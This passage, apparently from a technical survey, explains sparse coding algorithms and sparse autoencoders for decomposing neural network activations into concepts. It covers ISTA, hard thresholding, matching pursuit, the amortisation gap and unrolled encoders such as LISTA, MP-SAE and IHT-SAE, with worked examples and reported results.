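In the two-concept example, the observation (1, 0.1) has the readings 1 and 0.988. With α = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the first gradient step gives (0.5, 0.494), and the threshold lowers this to (0.45, 0.444). The iterations approach (0.606, 0.306). The difference between the two strengths converges as slowly as it did in gradient descent, so ISTA needs 228 iterations to bring it within 1% of its final value. By the bounds, 462 iterations of ISTA or 42 of FISTA guarantee an objective within 0.001 of the minimum. Even then, the code could be off by 0.22 along the pattern in which one strength rises as the other falls.

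The exact L1 solution, (0.606, 0.306), is also inaccurate here. The true code is (1, 0), so its error is 0.50, as large as the least-squares error. Raising the penalty to λ = 0.7 reduces the second strength to zero, but also shrinks the first to 0.3. The analyst can restore the first strength to 1 by refitting the selected concept with least squares. The section "Errors that the sparsity penalty itself causes" covers this shrinkage further.

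As with ridge, the sign of the noise matters. For noise (0, v), the L1 solution keeps the second concept at zero as long as v is between −7λ and λ/7, or between −0.7 and 0.014 at λ = 0.1. The noise (0, −0.1) therefore gives the code (0.9, 0), with an error of only 0.1. Positive noise makes the activation look more like the second concept, and penalizing total strength protects little against that.

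### Iterative hard thresholding

*Iterative hard thresholding* uses the same gradient step, then keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. It requires choosing k in advance instead of λ, and it does not shrink the strengths it keeps. Each iteration takes about as much computation as one of ISTA, plus a partial sort.

Blumensath and Davies (2008), in *Iterative Hard Thresholding for Compressed Sensing*, proved that for a code with at most k active concepts and a suitable step size, the error after t iterations satisfies

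‖ẑₜ − z‖ ≤ 2⁻ᵗ‖z‖ + 4‖e‖.

The proof bounds the error after one iteration. If every set of 3k directions is close enough to perpendicular, the gradient step leaves at most a quarter of the old error on the entries that matter and adds at most ‖e‖. Keeping the k largest entries at most doubles this error, because it gives the k-sparse code closest to the gradient step's output, which is at least as close as the true code. Each iteration therefore reduces the old error to at most half and adds at most 2‖e‖. Later iterations also halve these additions, so they total at most 4‖e‖. If the code is 100 times as long as the noise, seven iterations bring the error below 5‖e‖.

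"Close enough" means a restricted isometry constant δ₃ₖ below about 0.067. A single pair of directions with a cosine above 0.067 violates this, so even for k = 1 the theorem does not cover 32,768 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, whose coherence is about 0.09. The algorithm can still work when the condition fails. In the two-concept example the cosine is 0.96, yet with k = 1 and α = 0.5 the successive codes for the observation (1, 0.1) are (0.5, 0), (0.75, 0), (0.875, 0) and so on, approaching the true code. A method with a stronger guarantee can also do worse in numerical tests, because the theorems bound the worst case and the tests use typical signals. Blumensath and Davies point out that their method had done worse in such tests than L1 minimisation and than orthogonal matching pursuit, which had much weaker guarantees at the time.

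### Matching pursuit and its orthogonal version

*Matching pursuit*, which Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang introduced in 1993, adds one concept at a time:

1. Find the concept i whose reading dᵢ·r is largest in absolute value.
2. Add that reading to the concept's strength.
3. Subtract the same amount of dᵢ from the residual.

Step 3 lowers the squared length of the residual by exactly (dᵢ·r)², so the fit never gets worse. It also makes the residual perpendicular to the concept just chosen. Later subtractions can make the residual no longer perpendicular to that concept, so the algorithm may have to choose it again.

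*Orthogonal matching pursuit* chooses concepts in the same way, but after each choice it uses least squares to recompute the strengths of all the concepts chosen so far. This keeps the residual perpendicular to every chosen concept, so none is chosen twice. The refit adds computation that grows with the number of concepts already chosen.

Without noise, orthogonal matching pursuit finds the exact code in k steps if (2k − 1)μ < 1, where k is the number of active concepts and μ is the coherence. This is the same limit on k that guarantees a unique code. Suppose the largest strength is 1. Interference can lower the reading of the strongest concept to 1 − (k − 1)μ and raise that of an inactive concept to kμ, so under this condition an active concept always has the largest reading. After the refit, the residual is again a combination of the k active directions, so the same reasoning applies at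 every step. With noise, an active concept still has the largest reading if the gap between those two bounds, 1 − (2k − 1)μ, is more than twice the largest noise reading.

For the observation (1, 0.1), both pursuits choose the first concept, because its reading of 1 exceeds the second concept's 0.988. They give it strength 1, which leaves the residual (0, 0.1). Stopping at this residual, which has length 0.1, gives the true code. A second step adds the second concept, whose reading on the residual is 0.028. Matching pursuit then returns (1, 0.028), while orthogonal matching pursuit refits both strengths and returns the least-squares code (0.657, 0.357), which is much further from the true code. When the directions are nearly parallel, leaving out the refit damps the noise much as stopping gradient descent early does.

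Neither pursuit protects against a wrong first choice, which happens in this example when the second coordinate of the noise exceeds 0.143, the threshold found in the previous section.

### Gradient pursuit

Orthogonal matching pursuit is awkward to run inside a language model. In Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024), Lewis Smith gives two reasons. The usual version allows negative strengths, while sparse autoencoders have nonnegative ones, and exact least-squares solvers run poorly on graphics processors and similar chips. Smith therefore used *gradient pursuit*, which replaces the exact refit with one gradient step:

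1. Add the concept with the largest reading to the chosen set.
2. Let g contain the readings of the chosen concepts and zeros elsewhere.
3. Compute c = Dg, the change in the reconstruction per unit of step size.
4. Change the code by ((c·r)/(c·c))g, and set any negative strengths to zero.

The readings used to choose a concept also give the gradient, so the update adds little work. The step size in the last line minimises the squared residual along g, so the fit cannot get worse before clipping. As in the other pursuits, the number of steps limits the noise. A step may choose a concept that is already active, so the code can have fewer active concepts than steps, although Smith found that this rarely happens.

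### The example compared

The table applies the algorithms to two observations. The true code is (1, 0) in both, and the second has slightly more noise.

| Method | Code for (1, 0.1) | Error | Code for (1, 0.15) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.1 | (0.606, 0.306) | 0.50 | (0.435, 0.485) | 0.74 |
| L1, λ = 0.7 | (0.3, 0) | 0.70 | (0.129, 0.179) | 0.89 |
| Hard thresholding, k = 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | (0, 1.002) | 1.42 |
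| Any pursuit, 1 step | (1, 0) | 0 | (0, 1.002) | 1.42 |
| Matching or gradient pursuit, 2 steps | (1, 0.028) | 0.03 | (0.038, 1.002) | 1.39 |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit, 2 steps | (0.657, 0.357) | 0.495 | (0.486, 0.536) | 0.74 |

For this dictionary, the L1 code changes continuously with the activation, so a little more noise makes it only a little worse, whereas the methods that pick a single concept switch abruptly from the right one to the wrong one. Which behaviour is better depends on the use. The abrupt switch matters little to someone who only needs to know that one of two similar concepts is present, but it could badly mislead someone who will act on the distinction.

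### When to stop

For ISTA and FISTA, the penalty controls the noise and the number of iterations only determines how accurately the algorithm solves the L1 problem. The analyst can run them until the code stops changing. In the pursuits, every further step risks adding a concept that fits noise, so the stopping rule does the regularising. There are three common rules:

- Stop after k steps.
- Stop when the length of the residual falls to the noise level δ, as in the discrepancy principle.
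- Stop when no remaining reading is larger than noise alone would produce.

Blumensath and Davies also prove an error bound for the second rule. Under their condition on the dictionary, the error for a k-sparse code is at most 1.07(δ + 2‖e‖) once hard thresholding reaches a residual of length at most δ. When directions nearly coincide, a short residual doesn't show that the algorithm chose the right concept. For the observation (1, 0.15), the second rule accepts the wrong concept because it leaves a residual of length 0.136, shorter than the right concept's 0.15.

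A fixed k avoids having to estimate the noise level but assigns as many concepts to a simple input as to a complicated one. *From Flat to Hierarchical* notes that matching pursuit at least lets an analyst increase k without retraining, because each step improves the reconstruction.

### Strengths that fall off steeply

Suppose one concept has strength 10, another has strength 1, and their directions are perpendicular. A third concept is inactive, but its direction has a cosine of 0.2 with the first and 0 with the second. The readings are 10, 1 and 2, so keeping the two largest selects the inactive concept and misses the second. Matching pursuit subtracts the first concept and then recomputes the readings. They are now 0, 1 and 0, so it selects the second concept.

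The coherence argument above can be repeated for strengths that fall by at least a fixed factor. If each strength is at most q times the next larger one, all the strengths together add up to less than 1/(1 − q) times the largest, however many concepts are active. The first choice is then right whenever

μ < (1 − q)/(1 + q).

For q = ½ the limit is ⅓, whatever the value of k. For equal strengths, the argument covers only about five active concepts with the 32,768 random directions of coherence 0.09. Strong concepts are easy to find first, and subtracting them removes the interference that would have hidden the weak ones. When the strengths are equal, no concept is easier to find first, and all the interference is present at the first choice.

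Vompa gives this as the reason matching pursuit did well on a language model. With 32 active concepts, replacing activations of Qwen3-4B with matching pursuit's reconstructions raised the model's loss by 0.041, compared with at least 0.098 for hard thresholding. On CLIP's image encoder, where the strengths were more even, the increases were 0.020 for matching pursuit and 0.023 for hard thresholding. Each algorithm was part of a trained encoder (covered in the next section) with its own dictionary, so the comparison does not isolate the algorithm's effect.

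### Inference-time optimisation

Trained sparse autoencoders provide dictionaries for real activations. *Inference-time optimisation* keeps the dictionary of a trained autoencoder, discards the encoder and solves for the code of each activation separately. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) defines this method with the L1 objective above. It needs no further training but takes more computation per input than running the encoder.

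Smith, at Google DeepMind, mainly wanted to judge dictionaries independently of their encoders. He ran gradient pursuit, at many sparsity levels, on the dictionaries of several autoencoders that the team had trained with different penalties on a one-layer language model. Deleting the activation raises the model's loss, and he measured how much of that increase the reconstruction avoids (*loss recovered*). At a given sparsity, gradient pursuit generally recovered clearly more than the original encoders. It did very poorly with a random dictionary of the same size, so the algorithm could not make up for bad directions.

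The best dictionary came from an autoencoder with 99 active concepts on average. It beat dictionaries trained for sparser codes even when the new code was sparse, for instance with 20 active concepts. Smith suggested training with more active concepts than an analyst wants to read and reducing their number afterwards. Keeping only the encoder's largest outputs led to the same conclusion.

It is less clear that the new codes are closer to the truth. For one interpretable concept, the encoder and gradient pursuit gave highly correlated strengths when the concept was strong but barely agreed when it was weak, so the better reconstruction might have come from uninterpretable adjustments at low strengths. However, gradient pursuit also did better than keeping the encoder's choice of concepts and optimising only their strengths, so part of the gain came from choosing different concepts. A quick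 manual inspection showed no obvious difference in interpretability.

Smith did not recommend replacing encoders without a more detailed study. Researchers at Anthropic had preferred autoencoders because a stronger algorithm might find concepts that the network itself cannot read out. Smith thought this concern applied mainly to learning a dictionary with such an algorithm, and less to using it with a dictionary that an autoencoder had already learned.

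### SpLiCE: words as concepts for images

An analyst can also build the dictionary from named concepts, so that nobody has to interpret the directions. CLIP makes this easy because it maps images and text to vectors in the same space. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) used the text vectors of 10,000 words and 5,000 two-word phrases as concept directions in 512 dimensions. They chose the most frequent words and phrases in the captions of a large image collection and removed near-duplicates, so that no two directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9.

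CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy different regions of the space, so Bhalla and colleagues subtracted the mean of each group before decomposing an image. They then solved the L1 problem with nonnegative strengths and chose a penalty that left 5 to 20 concepts active. Allowing negative strengths improved the reconstruction slightly but brought in concepts that were absent from the images.

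The codes preserved much of the information that CLIP uses for classification. On photographs of celebrities, glasses were detected with an accuracy of 0.91 from the original vectors and 0.88 from the reconstructions. Setting the strengths of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero lowered the accuracy for glasses to 0.69, while the accuracy for gender only fell from 0.97 to 0.96. The method also revealed a bias in the image collection CIFAR100, where "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman". At least 70 of the 600 images in that class showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed.

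The codes reconstructed the original vectors poorly, with cosine similarities that were often no better than those from random dictionaries. Bhalla and colleagues think that the missing part is mostly information without semantic content. Alternatively, the text directions may not match the directions CLIP uses for images. In either case the part e is large, and the stability bounds grow with ‖e‖, so they guarantee little about the individual strengths. The classification and editing results are better evidence that the codes are useful.

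### PaCE: removing concepts from a language model

*Parsimonious Concept Engineering* (PaCE; Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2024) decomposes a language model's activations as the model generates text. Its concept dictionary covers 40,000 frequent English words. GPT-4 wrote about 30 short contexts for each word, and the activations on these contexts gave one direction per word and layer. GPT-4 also marked which concepts were undesirable for a given task. At each chosen layer, PaCE computes a sparse code for the activation, sets the coefficients of the undesirable concepts to zero and rebuilds the activation. It then adds the residual back unchanged, because the residual may contain information that the dictionary lacks, such as grammar.

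Luo and colleagues coded all 40,000 concepts together because the concepts' directions overlap. Projecting out "harmful" alone would also remove part of every harmless concept that overlaps with it, whereas a joint code assigns those parts to the harmless concepts. Many of the directions are nearly linearly dependent, so the paper uses the *elastic net*, which adds a small quadratic penalty to the L1 penalty. This stabilises the code but tends to divide strength among similar concepts.

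PaCE was tested on attacks that had succeeded against Meta's Llama 2 chat models. For requests involving physical harm, it raised an automatic scorer's safety rating from 22.6% to 80.8% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 13.6% to 99.3% in the 13-billion one. Projecting out a single direction instead raised the ratings to 74.9% and 51.4%. With PaCE, scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 43.4% to 37.1% in the smaller model and from 54.9% to 54.1% in the larger one. PaCE also increased the smaller model's time per response from 12.4 to 44.8 seconds.

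The gains over the unmodified models are probably inflated, since the test included only prompts on which those models had already failed. The comparison with projection also changes both the method and the number of concepts removed, because PaCE removed 50 and projection removed one. The sparse code helped, but the number of concepts removed mattered more. When Luo and colleagues added the components of their method one by one, decomposing over 10,000 concepts raised the safety score from 50.2% to 57.6%, and removing the top 50 concepts raised it from 65.1% to 76.5%.

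They also compared solvers on the same dictionary:

| Solver | Seconds per decomposition | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal matching pursuit, k = 50 | 0.045 | 63.1% |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit, k = 100 | 0.182 | 64.4% |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit, k = 200 | 0.749 | 70.8% |
| Elastic net | 0.411 | 72.0% |

Quadrupling k made the pursuit about 17 times slower. The search for the next concept takes the same time at every step, so the refits probably took most of the time. The pursuit was much faster than the elastic net for short codes, but by k = 200 it was slower and still scored slightly lower.

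### Stored activations as a dictionary

*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) later used matching pursuit with a dictionary that needs almost no training. The method goes through a set of activations, approximates each one using those already in the dictionary, and adds it if the error exceeds a threshold. About a million activations are enough, whereas sparse autoencoders use hundreds of millions. For GPT-2, this took 8 minutes instead of two to eight hours, and the method needed little enough compute to be practical for the 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

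On two Pythia models, ITDA generally reconstructed activations better than the original type of sparse autoencoder but worse than newer types that keep a fixed number of concepts. On Gemma 2 2B, its reconstructions were much worse than those of the available autoencoders. Leask and colleagues recommend ITDA mainly where training an autoencoder is too expensive.

Each dictionary entry is labeled with the word and text that produced it, but the label can mislead. One entry in the 70-billion-parameter model came from the word "a", yet it responded most strongly to offers of help with homework, the subject of the surrounding text. A stored activation is itself a mixture of concepts, so a sparse code over such entries shows which earlier activations the new one resembles but may not separate the concepts they share.

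## Sparse autoencoders and the cost of one-pass inference

An iterative solver starts from zero on every activation, which is slow when an analyst wants codes for hundreds of millions of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns to predict the code directly. Statisticians call this *amortised inference*, because the computation used for one training run is spread over all later predictions. In a test on a single graphics processor reported in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a trained encoder processed about 1.8 million activations per second, while orthogonal matching pursuit processed about 13,000.

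### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE consists of an encoder, which computes the code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from it:

ẑ = σ(W(y − b) + c) and ŷ = Dẑ + b.

The n × m matrix W produces one reading per concept. The vector b is a learned baseline activation, c is a list of n offsets, and σ is a simple nonlinear function that sets most readings to zero. Training adjusts W, D, b and c together to minimise

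‖y − ŷ‖² + λS(ẑ),

where S measures how far the code is from sparse. The columns of D have length 1. Otherwise, as O'Neill and colleagues note, training could lower an L1 penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths, without making the code any sparser.

Three versions are in wide use:

- *ReLU with L1* replaces negative readings with zero and penalises the sum of the strengths.
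- *TopK* keeps the k largest readings and sets the others to zero, so it needs no penalty.
- *JumpReLU* learns a threshold for each concept. Readings above the threshold pass through unchanged, the others become zero, and the penalty is the number of active concepts.

Suppose three readings are 1, 0.3 and −0.2. A ReLU with an offset of −0.25 returns (0.75, 0.05, 0), a JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.25 returns (1, 0.3, 0), and TopK with k = 1 returns (1, 0, 0). JumpReLU and TopK select which concepts are active without changing the estimated strengths of those they keep.

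*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) reviews the difficulties of each version. The L1 penalty shrinks the strengths of active concepts (see "Errors that the sparsity penalty itself causes"). TopK sends no training signal to the concepts it leaves out, so it needs an extra loss term to revive concepts that never become active. In JumpReLU, a tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the number of active concepts the same, so the true gradient is zero and training has to use an approximation.

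*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses JumpReLU because it gave a slightly better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. The suite covers every layer of Google's Gemma 3 language models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, at three places per layer. Its dictionaries have about 16,000 or 256,000 concepts, and up to a million at four selected layers of each model. The training targets range from 10 to 150 active concepts. According to Google DeepMind (2025), producing the suite, which also includes related kinds of networks, required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller project, which used 14 graphics processors to train SAEs for all layers of two Qwen3 chat models, with 1.7 and 4 billion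 parameters, and for some layers of an 8-billion-parameter one.

### One step of an iterative solver

The encoder closely resembles the first iteration of the algorithms in the previous section. Starting from z = 0, the residual is the whole activation, so the gradient step of ISTA gives αDᵀy. If strengths cannot be negative, the soft threshold then gives

ẑ = ReLU(αDᵀy − αλ).

This is a ReLU encoder with W = αDᵀ and every offset equal to −αλ (taking b as zero). The first iteration of iterative hard thresholding keeps the k largest entries of αDᵀy, as a TopK encoder does. If the penalty is instead on the number of active concepts, the first step of the corresponding algorithm sets entries below √(2αλ) to zero, as a JumpReLU encoder with that threshold does.

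Training can move W away from αDᵀ. McDougall and colleagues start with W = Dᵀ and then let the two matrices change independently. In the two-concept example, training could turn W into the pseudo-inverse, which amplifies noise fivefold. The first step of ISTA, with α = 0.5, multiplies noise by at most 0.7 but leaves the interference in place. A trained encoder can fall anywhere between these two.

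A one-pass encoder cannot use the residual to correct its estimate. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* that one-step recovery has guarantees only for dictionaries with low coherence. They give this as the reason one-pass SAEs tend to learn nearly perpendicular directions.

### The amortisation gap

The *amortisation gap* is the accuracy lost by predicting codes with a fixed encoder instead of optimising each one. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap vanishes only when the family of encoders is flexible enough to produce the best sparse code for every activation and training finds the encoder that does so.

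O'Neill and colleagues prove that the usual encoder, a linear map followed by a ReLU, must get some codes wrong. Their theorem assumes that there are more concepts than dimensions, that at least two concepts can be active together, and that sparse optimisation would succeed with the given dictionary.

The colour example, with its three directions in a plane, shows why. Assume again that at most two colours are active and strengths cannot be negative, so every activation has exactly one code. Let r be the row of W used to detect red.

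1. When red is active alone, the reading must equal its strength, so r·d_red = 1.
2. When green is also active, the reading for red must stay the same whatever the strength of green. This requires r·d_green = 0.
3. The same argument for blue gives r·d_blue = 0.

But green and blue point in different directions, and in a plane only the zero vector is perpendicular to both, which cannot satisfy the first condition. With n concepts in m dimensions, the conditions become WD = I, which is impossible for n > m because WD has rank at most m. O'Neill and colleagues prove the theorem without offsets and note that it generalises to encoders that have them.

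A more complex nonlinearity does not help if it acts on each reading separately. Unless r is perpendicular to the other directions, a strong red can produce the same reading as a weaker red plus interference, and no function of that reading can distinguish the two cases. TopK compares readings, but it does not remove interference from the ones it selects.

The errors can be large. Suppose red has strength 1 and green 0.4, and the encoder is ReLU(Dᵀy). Directions 120 degrees apart have a dot product of −0.5, so the reading for red is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and the reading for green is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. The encoder returns (0.8, 0, 0). It underestimates red and misses green, even without noise.

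The theorem concerns exact recovery of every allowed code and does not quantify the gap on typical data. O'Neill and colleagues contrast it with earlier proofs that, when the codes are random, an encoder close to the true dictionary finds the active concepts with high probability. Finding the active concepts is also easier than recovering their strengths. The single-ReLU results of Ivanitskiy and colleagues, described earlier, only require active readings to lie above inactive ones, and an analyst could then refit the strengths by least squares.

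### Measuring the gap with known concepts

O'Neill and colleagues measured how much accuracy the one-pass encoder loses, using artificial 8-dimensional activations generated from 16 concepts, with 3 active at a time. The problem is solvable if the concept directions are in general position, because any six of them are then linearly independent and no two codes with three active concepts produce the same activation. The score was the average absolute correlation between the strength of each true concept and the strength of its matched learned concept.

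They first trained the encoders to predict the true codes from the activations. An encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE's encoder. Encoders with wider and narrower hidden layers all overtook the SAE after roughly the same total computation. The gap was slightly bigger in a larger version with 200 dimensions and 1,000 concepts, 20 of them active.

In the next experiment, each method had the true dictionary but had to infer the codes. The deeper encoder scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE, and the best scores came from starting with the SAE's code and optimising it further for each activation.

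When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, sparse coding predicted the codes over 10% better than the others. (The section "Learning the concept directions from activations" covers how much the encoder and the dictionary each limit recovery.) Sparse coding's lead over the SAE was largest for the combinations of n, m and k where compressed sensing predicts recovery is possible. This fits the theorem, since a better solver helps little where the activation does not determine the code. Sparse coding also stayed ahead when some concepts were much more common and stronger than others, but by less.

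These tests probably understate the gap in one respect, because the sparse coding method used simple gradient descent, and a dedicated lasso solver did considerably better. But the tests also favour iteration, because the artificial activations contained no noise. Every activation was an exact sum of three concept directions, so a closer fit could not come from fitting noise.

### Measuring the gap in language models

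O'Neill and colleagues then trained three methods on 768-dimensional activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small. Each method learned 16,896 concepts from 406 million tokens of web text. The first was a standard ReLU SAE. The second replaced the SAE's encoder with one that had a hidden layer of 8,448 units. The third was an iterative sparse coding method with 100 steps per batch.

Nobody knows the true concepts of GPT-2, so the evaluation measured how well a language model could explain the learned ones. GPT-4o was given the ten tokens on which a concept was strongest, together with the words the concept promotes or suppresses in the output, and wrote an explanation. A second copy of GPT-4o used the explanation to predict which new examples would activate the concept. The score was F1, which combines the share of predicted activations that were correct with the share of real activations that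 were predicted. The evaluation covered 500 random concepts per method.

| Method | Normalised squared error | Active concepts | Concepts that never activate | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.061 | 36 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| Deeper encoder | 0.055 | 31 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Iterative sparse coding | 0.070 | about 19 | none | about 0.6 |

The deeper encoder reconstructed activations better with fewer active concepts, and its concepts were much easier to explain. This is evidence against the idea that complex encoders produce unintelligible concepts. It is weaker evidence that complex encoders close the amortisation gap, because the iterative method should suffer least from that gap but did no better than the SAE. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the iterative method's result to poor tuning and say that the deeper encoder's better results still need an explanation.

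A median F1 of about 0.6 is weak, because answering "active" every time scores 0.67 when there are equal numbers of activating and non-activating examples. The explanations and the comparison were also based on the strongest activations, so they leave out the weak ones, where encoders are most likely to disagree.

The three methods also learned different dictionaries. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* tests the encoder alone by freezing a trained dictionary and replacing the trained encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit. In the most compressed dictionary, where each direction had just 7 learned values, the fraction of the language model's loss recovered rose by 0.073 on Qwen2.5-3B and by 0.118 on Llama-3.2-1B. The gain was largest for this dictionary, so ordinary SAEs may lose less by using a trained encoder. Pursuit needs more than a hundred times the compute per activation, so the paper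 recommends it for offline analysis and the trained encoder for live use.

Part of a trained SAE's error can be removed without iteration. Yin and colleagues replaced the fixed nonlinearity with a trainable ratio of two polynomials, shared by all concepts, and then fine-tuned the whole SAE. This added 20 parameters and took at most about 25 minutes on one consumer graphics processor. At the same sparsity, it improved reconstruction for all three standard SAE versions and on all three language models tested. The new function still acts on each reading separately, so the theorem's obstacle remains, but the improvement shows that one-pass inference does not account for all of a standard SAE's error.

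### LISTA

A second pass, applied to the residual, begins to correct the code in the colour example. The first pass returned (0.8, 0, 0) for the true code (1, 0.4, 0). The residual is therefore 0.2d_red + 0.4d_green, and its readings are 0 for red, 0.3 for green and −0.3 for blue. Adding these to the code and removing negative strengths gives (0.8, 0.3, 0). Two more passes give (0.95, 0.3, 0) and then (0.95, 0.375, 0), and further passes continue towards the true code. The first pass missed green because red masked it, and green appeared once the encoder had subtracted most of red.

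The rank argument no longer applies, because the nonlinear step between passes determines which concepts to subtract. *Unrolling* the algorithm means running a fixed number of these passes as the layers of a network and training all the layers together.

Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun introduced the idea in 2010 with LISTA, or learned ISTA. An ISTA iteration applies the soft threshold to

(I − αDᵀD)z + αDᵀy.

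The first term keeps the current code and subtracts the interference that this code predicts. The second term contains the readings of the activation, as in a one-pass encoder. LISTA replaces I − αDᵀD, αDᵀ and the thresholds with freely trained parameters that can differ between layers. Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite Gregor and LeCun's finding that 10 to 20 such layers matched the quality FISTA reached in over 100 iterations. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) uses LISTA to explain SAEs, whose encoder is the one-layer case.

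Full LISTA corrects for interference with an n × n matrix, where n is the number of concepts in the dictionary. For 32,768 concepts, this matrix has 1.07 billion entries per layer, eight times as many as a one-pass encoder for 4,096-dimensional activations. Two recent designs avoid this matrix by computing the residual with the decoder's dictionary.

### MP-SAE

*From Flat to Hierarchical* introduced MP-SAE, which uses matching pursuit as its encoder. Training adjusts the dictionary by passing gradients back through all the matching pursuit steps. MP-SAE has no separate matrix W, so it has about half as many parameters as a standard SAE with the same dictionary size.

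On four vision models, MP-SAE explained more of the variance than standard SAEs with the same number of active concepts. Costa and colleagues found the same for small images of handwritten digits. With ten active concepts per image, MP-SAE kept improving with larger dictionaries after the one-pass SAEs had stopped improving. The concepts it selected first looked like whole digits, and later ones added individual pen strokes.

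Better reconstruction does not show that the concepts are right, so *From Flat to Hierarchical* also used artificial data with 20 known concepts, some of which were subtypes of others. When related concepts overlapped slightly or moderately, MP-SAE recovered both the overlaps between subtypes and the separation between subtypes and their parents. Each of the other SAEs distorted one of these two relationships. When the overlap was high, MP-SAE's recovery also got worse.

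On CLIP's vectors for pictures and captions, standard SAEs mostly learned concepts that responded only to pictures or only to captions, while MP-SAE learned many that responded to both. The paper's hypothesis is that MP-SAE's first steps remove whatever is specific to pictures or to captions, which leaves the shared content in the residual. The paper presents MP-SAE as a tool for finding hierarchical concepts, not as a generally superior design. Greedy selection may be fragile under extreme noise, although the standard SAEs also failed in that condition.

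### IHT-SAE

MP-SAE finds one concept per step, so 100 active concepts require at least 100 steps in sequence. Vompa proposed IHT-SAE, which unrolls iterative hard thresholding and updates all the strengths at once. It starts from the code of an ordinary TopK encoder and repeats

z ← TopK(z + ηₜDᵀ(y − b − Dz)),

with negative strengths set to zero. The only new parameters are the step sizes ηₜ, one per iteration. The number of iterations no longer depends on k, and each one takes about as much computation as a full pass through a TopK SAE.

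Vompa compared the designs on CLIP's image encoder and on the language model Qwen3-4B. Each design had 32 active concepts and four times as many concepts in total as dimensions. The added loss is the increase in the model's cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error, when the reconstruction replaces the activation. With the original activations, the losses were 1.70 for CLIP and 1.98 for Qwen3-4B.

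| Encoder | CLIP: variance explained | CLIP: added loss | Qwen3-4B: variance explained | Qwen3-4B: added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, one pass | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.9989 | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 iterations | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.9989 | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 8 iterations | 0.758 | 0.023 | 0.9989 | 0.125 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 iterations | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.9988 | 0.132 |
| MP-SAE, 32 steps | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.9990 | 0.041 |

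On CLIP, iteration clearly helped, and four iterations brought most of the benefit. On Qwen3-4B, 16 iterations of hard thresholding gave a worse loss than a single pass, while matching pursuit, using the same amount of compute, cut the added loss by more than half. Vompa attributes this to how steeply strengths fall off in the language model.

The variance explained on Qwen3-4B doesn't reflect these differences. A few extreme values probably account for most of the variance, so every method that captures them scores about 0.999. Each SAE was trained on only about 10 million activations, and those for Qwen3-4B came from simple children's stories, so the ranking could change with more training or more varied text.

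### Iteration and noise

Vompa also tested whether the encoders identify the right concepts when there is noise. The artificial data had 1,024 concepts in 128 dimensions, with up to 49 active, each at a strength of at least 0.1. The data had either no noise or noise with a tenth of the signal's power. Vompa concludes that iterative refinement recovers concepts beyond the limits of a single linear reading.

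The likely reason noise matters more to an iterative encoder is that iteration can remove interference, the larger error, but not noise. In this set-up, with random directions and ten active concepts, interference gives each reading an error of about 0.30, and noise adds an error of about 0.10. The squares of independent errors add, so the total is 0.32, and a one-pass encoder would hardly benefit from cleaner activations. Once iteration has removed the interference, noise is the main error, and it is as large as the weakest concepts.

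An encoder that fits the activation more closely can also fit the noise. In the two-concept example, even the exact L1 solution for the observation (1, 0.1) included the absent concept, so an encoder that minimised the loss perfectly would make the same error.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) found something similar on a larger scale by training SAEs on realistic artificial activations whose true concepts are known. As the concept directions overlapped more, MP-SAE explained more of the variance, while every other kind of SAE explained less. But MP-SAE's concepts also matched the true ones less well, and it detected them less accurately. The paper concludes that MP-SAE uses the overlaps to improve its reconstruction, and suggests this may be why simple encoders are so hard to beat in practice. In O'Neill and colleagues' noise-free tests, by contrast, the sparsest exact code was the true one, so a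 better solver came closer to it.

### Concepts the network may not use

The Anthropic researchers' concern, mentioned in the previous section, was that a stronger encoder might find concepts that the network cannot read out. A neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the activation and applies a simple nonlinear function, much as an SAE encoder does. If a concept only becomes visible after thirty rounds of subtraction, a single neuron cannot read it out, and the network may not be using it at all, even if it is a real pattern in the activations.

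O'Neill and colleagues consider this restriction too strict. They argue that activations are produced by many layers of attention and other processing, so an encoder should be able to match that complexity. This argument does not settle the matter, because under the linear mixing model a concept can be a complicated function of the input and still be easy to read from the activation.

Vompa answers more directly by citing a proof that transformers can carry out LISTA-like algorithms. A language model could therefore spread the rounds of subtraction over several layers and use concepts that no single neuron can read. Vompa acknowledges that it is unknown whether trained models do this.

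The added-loss results are only indirect evidence on this question. MP-SAE's low added loss on Qwen3-4B means that its reconstructions preserve more of the information the later layers use. But those layers receive the sum Dẑ, so a different code with nearly the same sum would have nearly the same effect. To find out whether the model uses a particular concept, an analyst has to change that concept's strength and observe the output.

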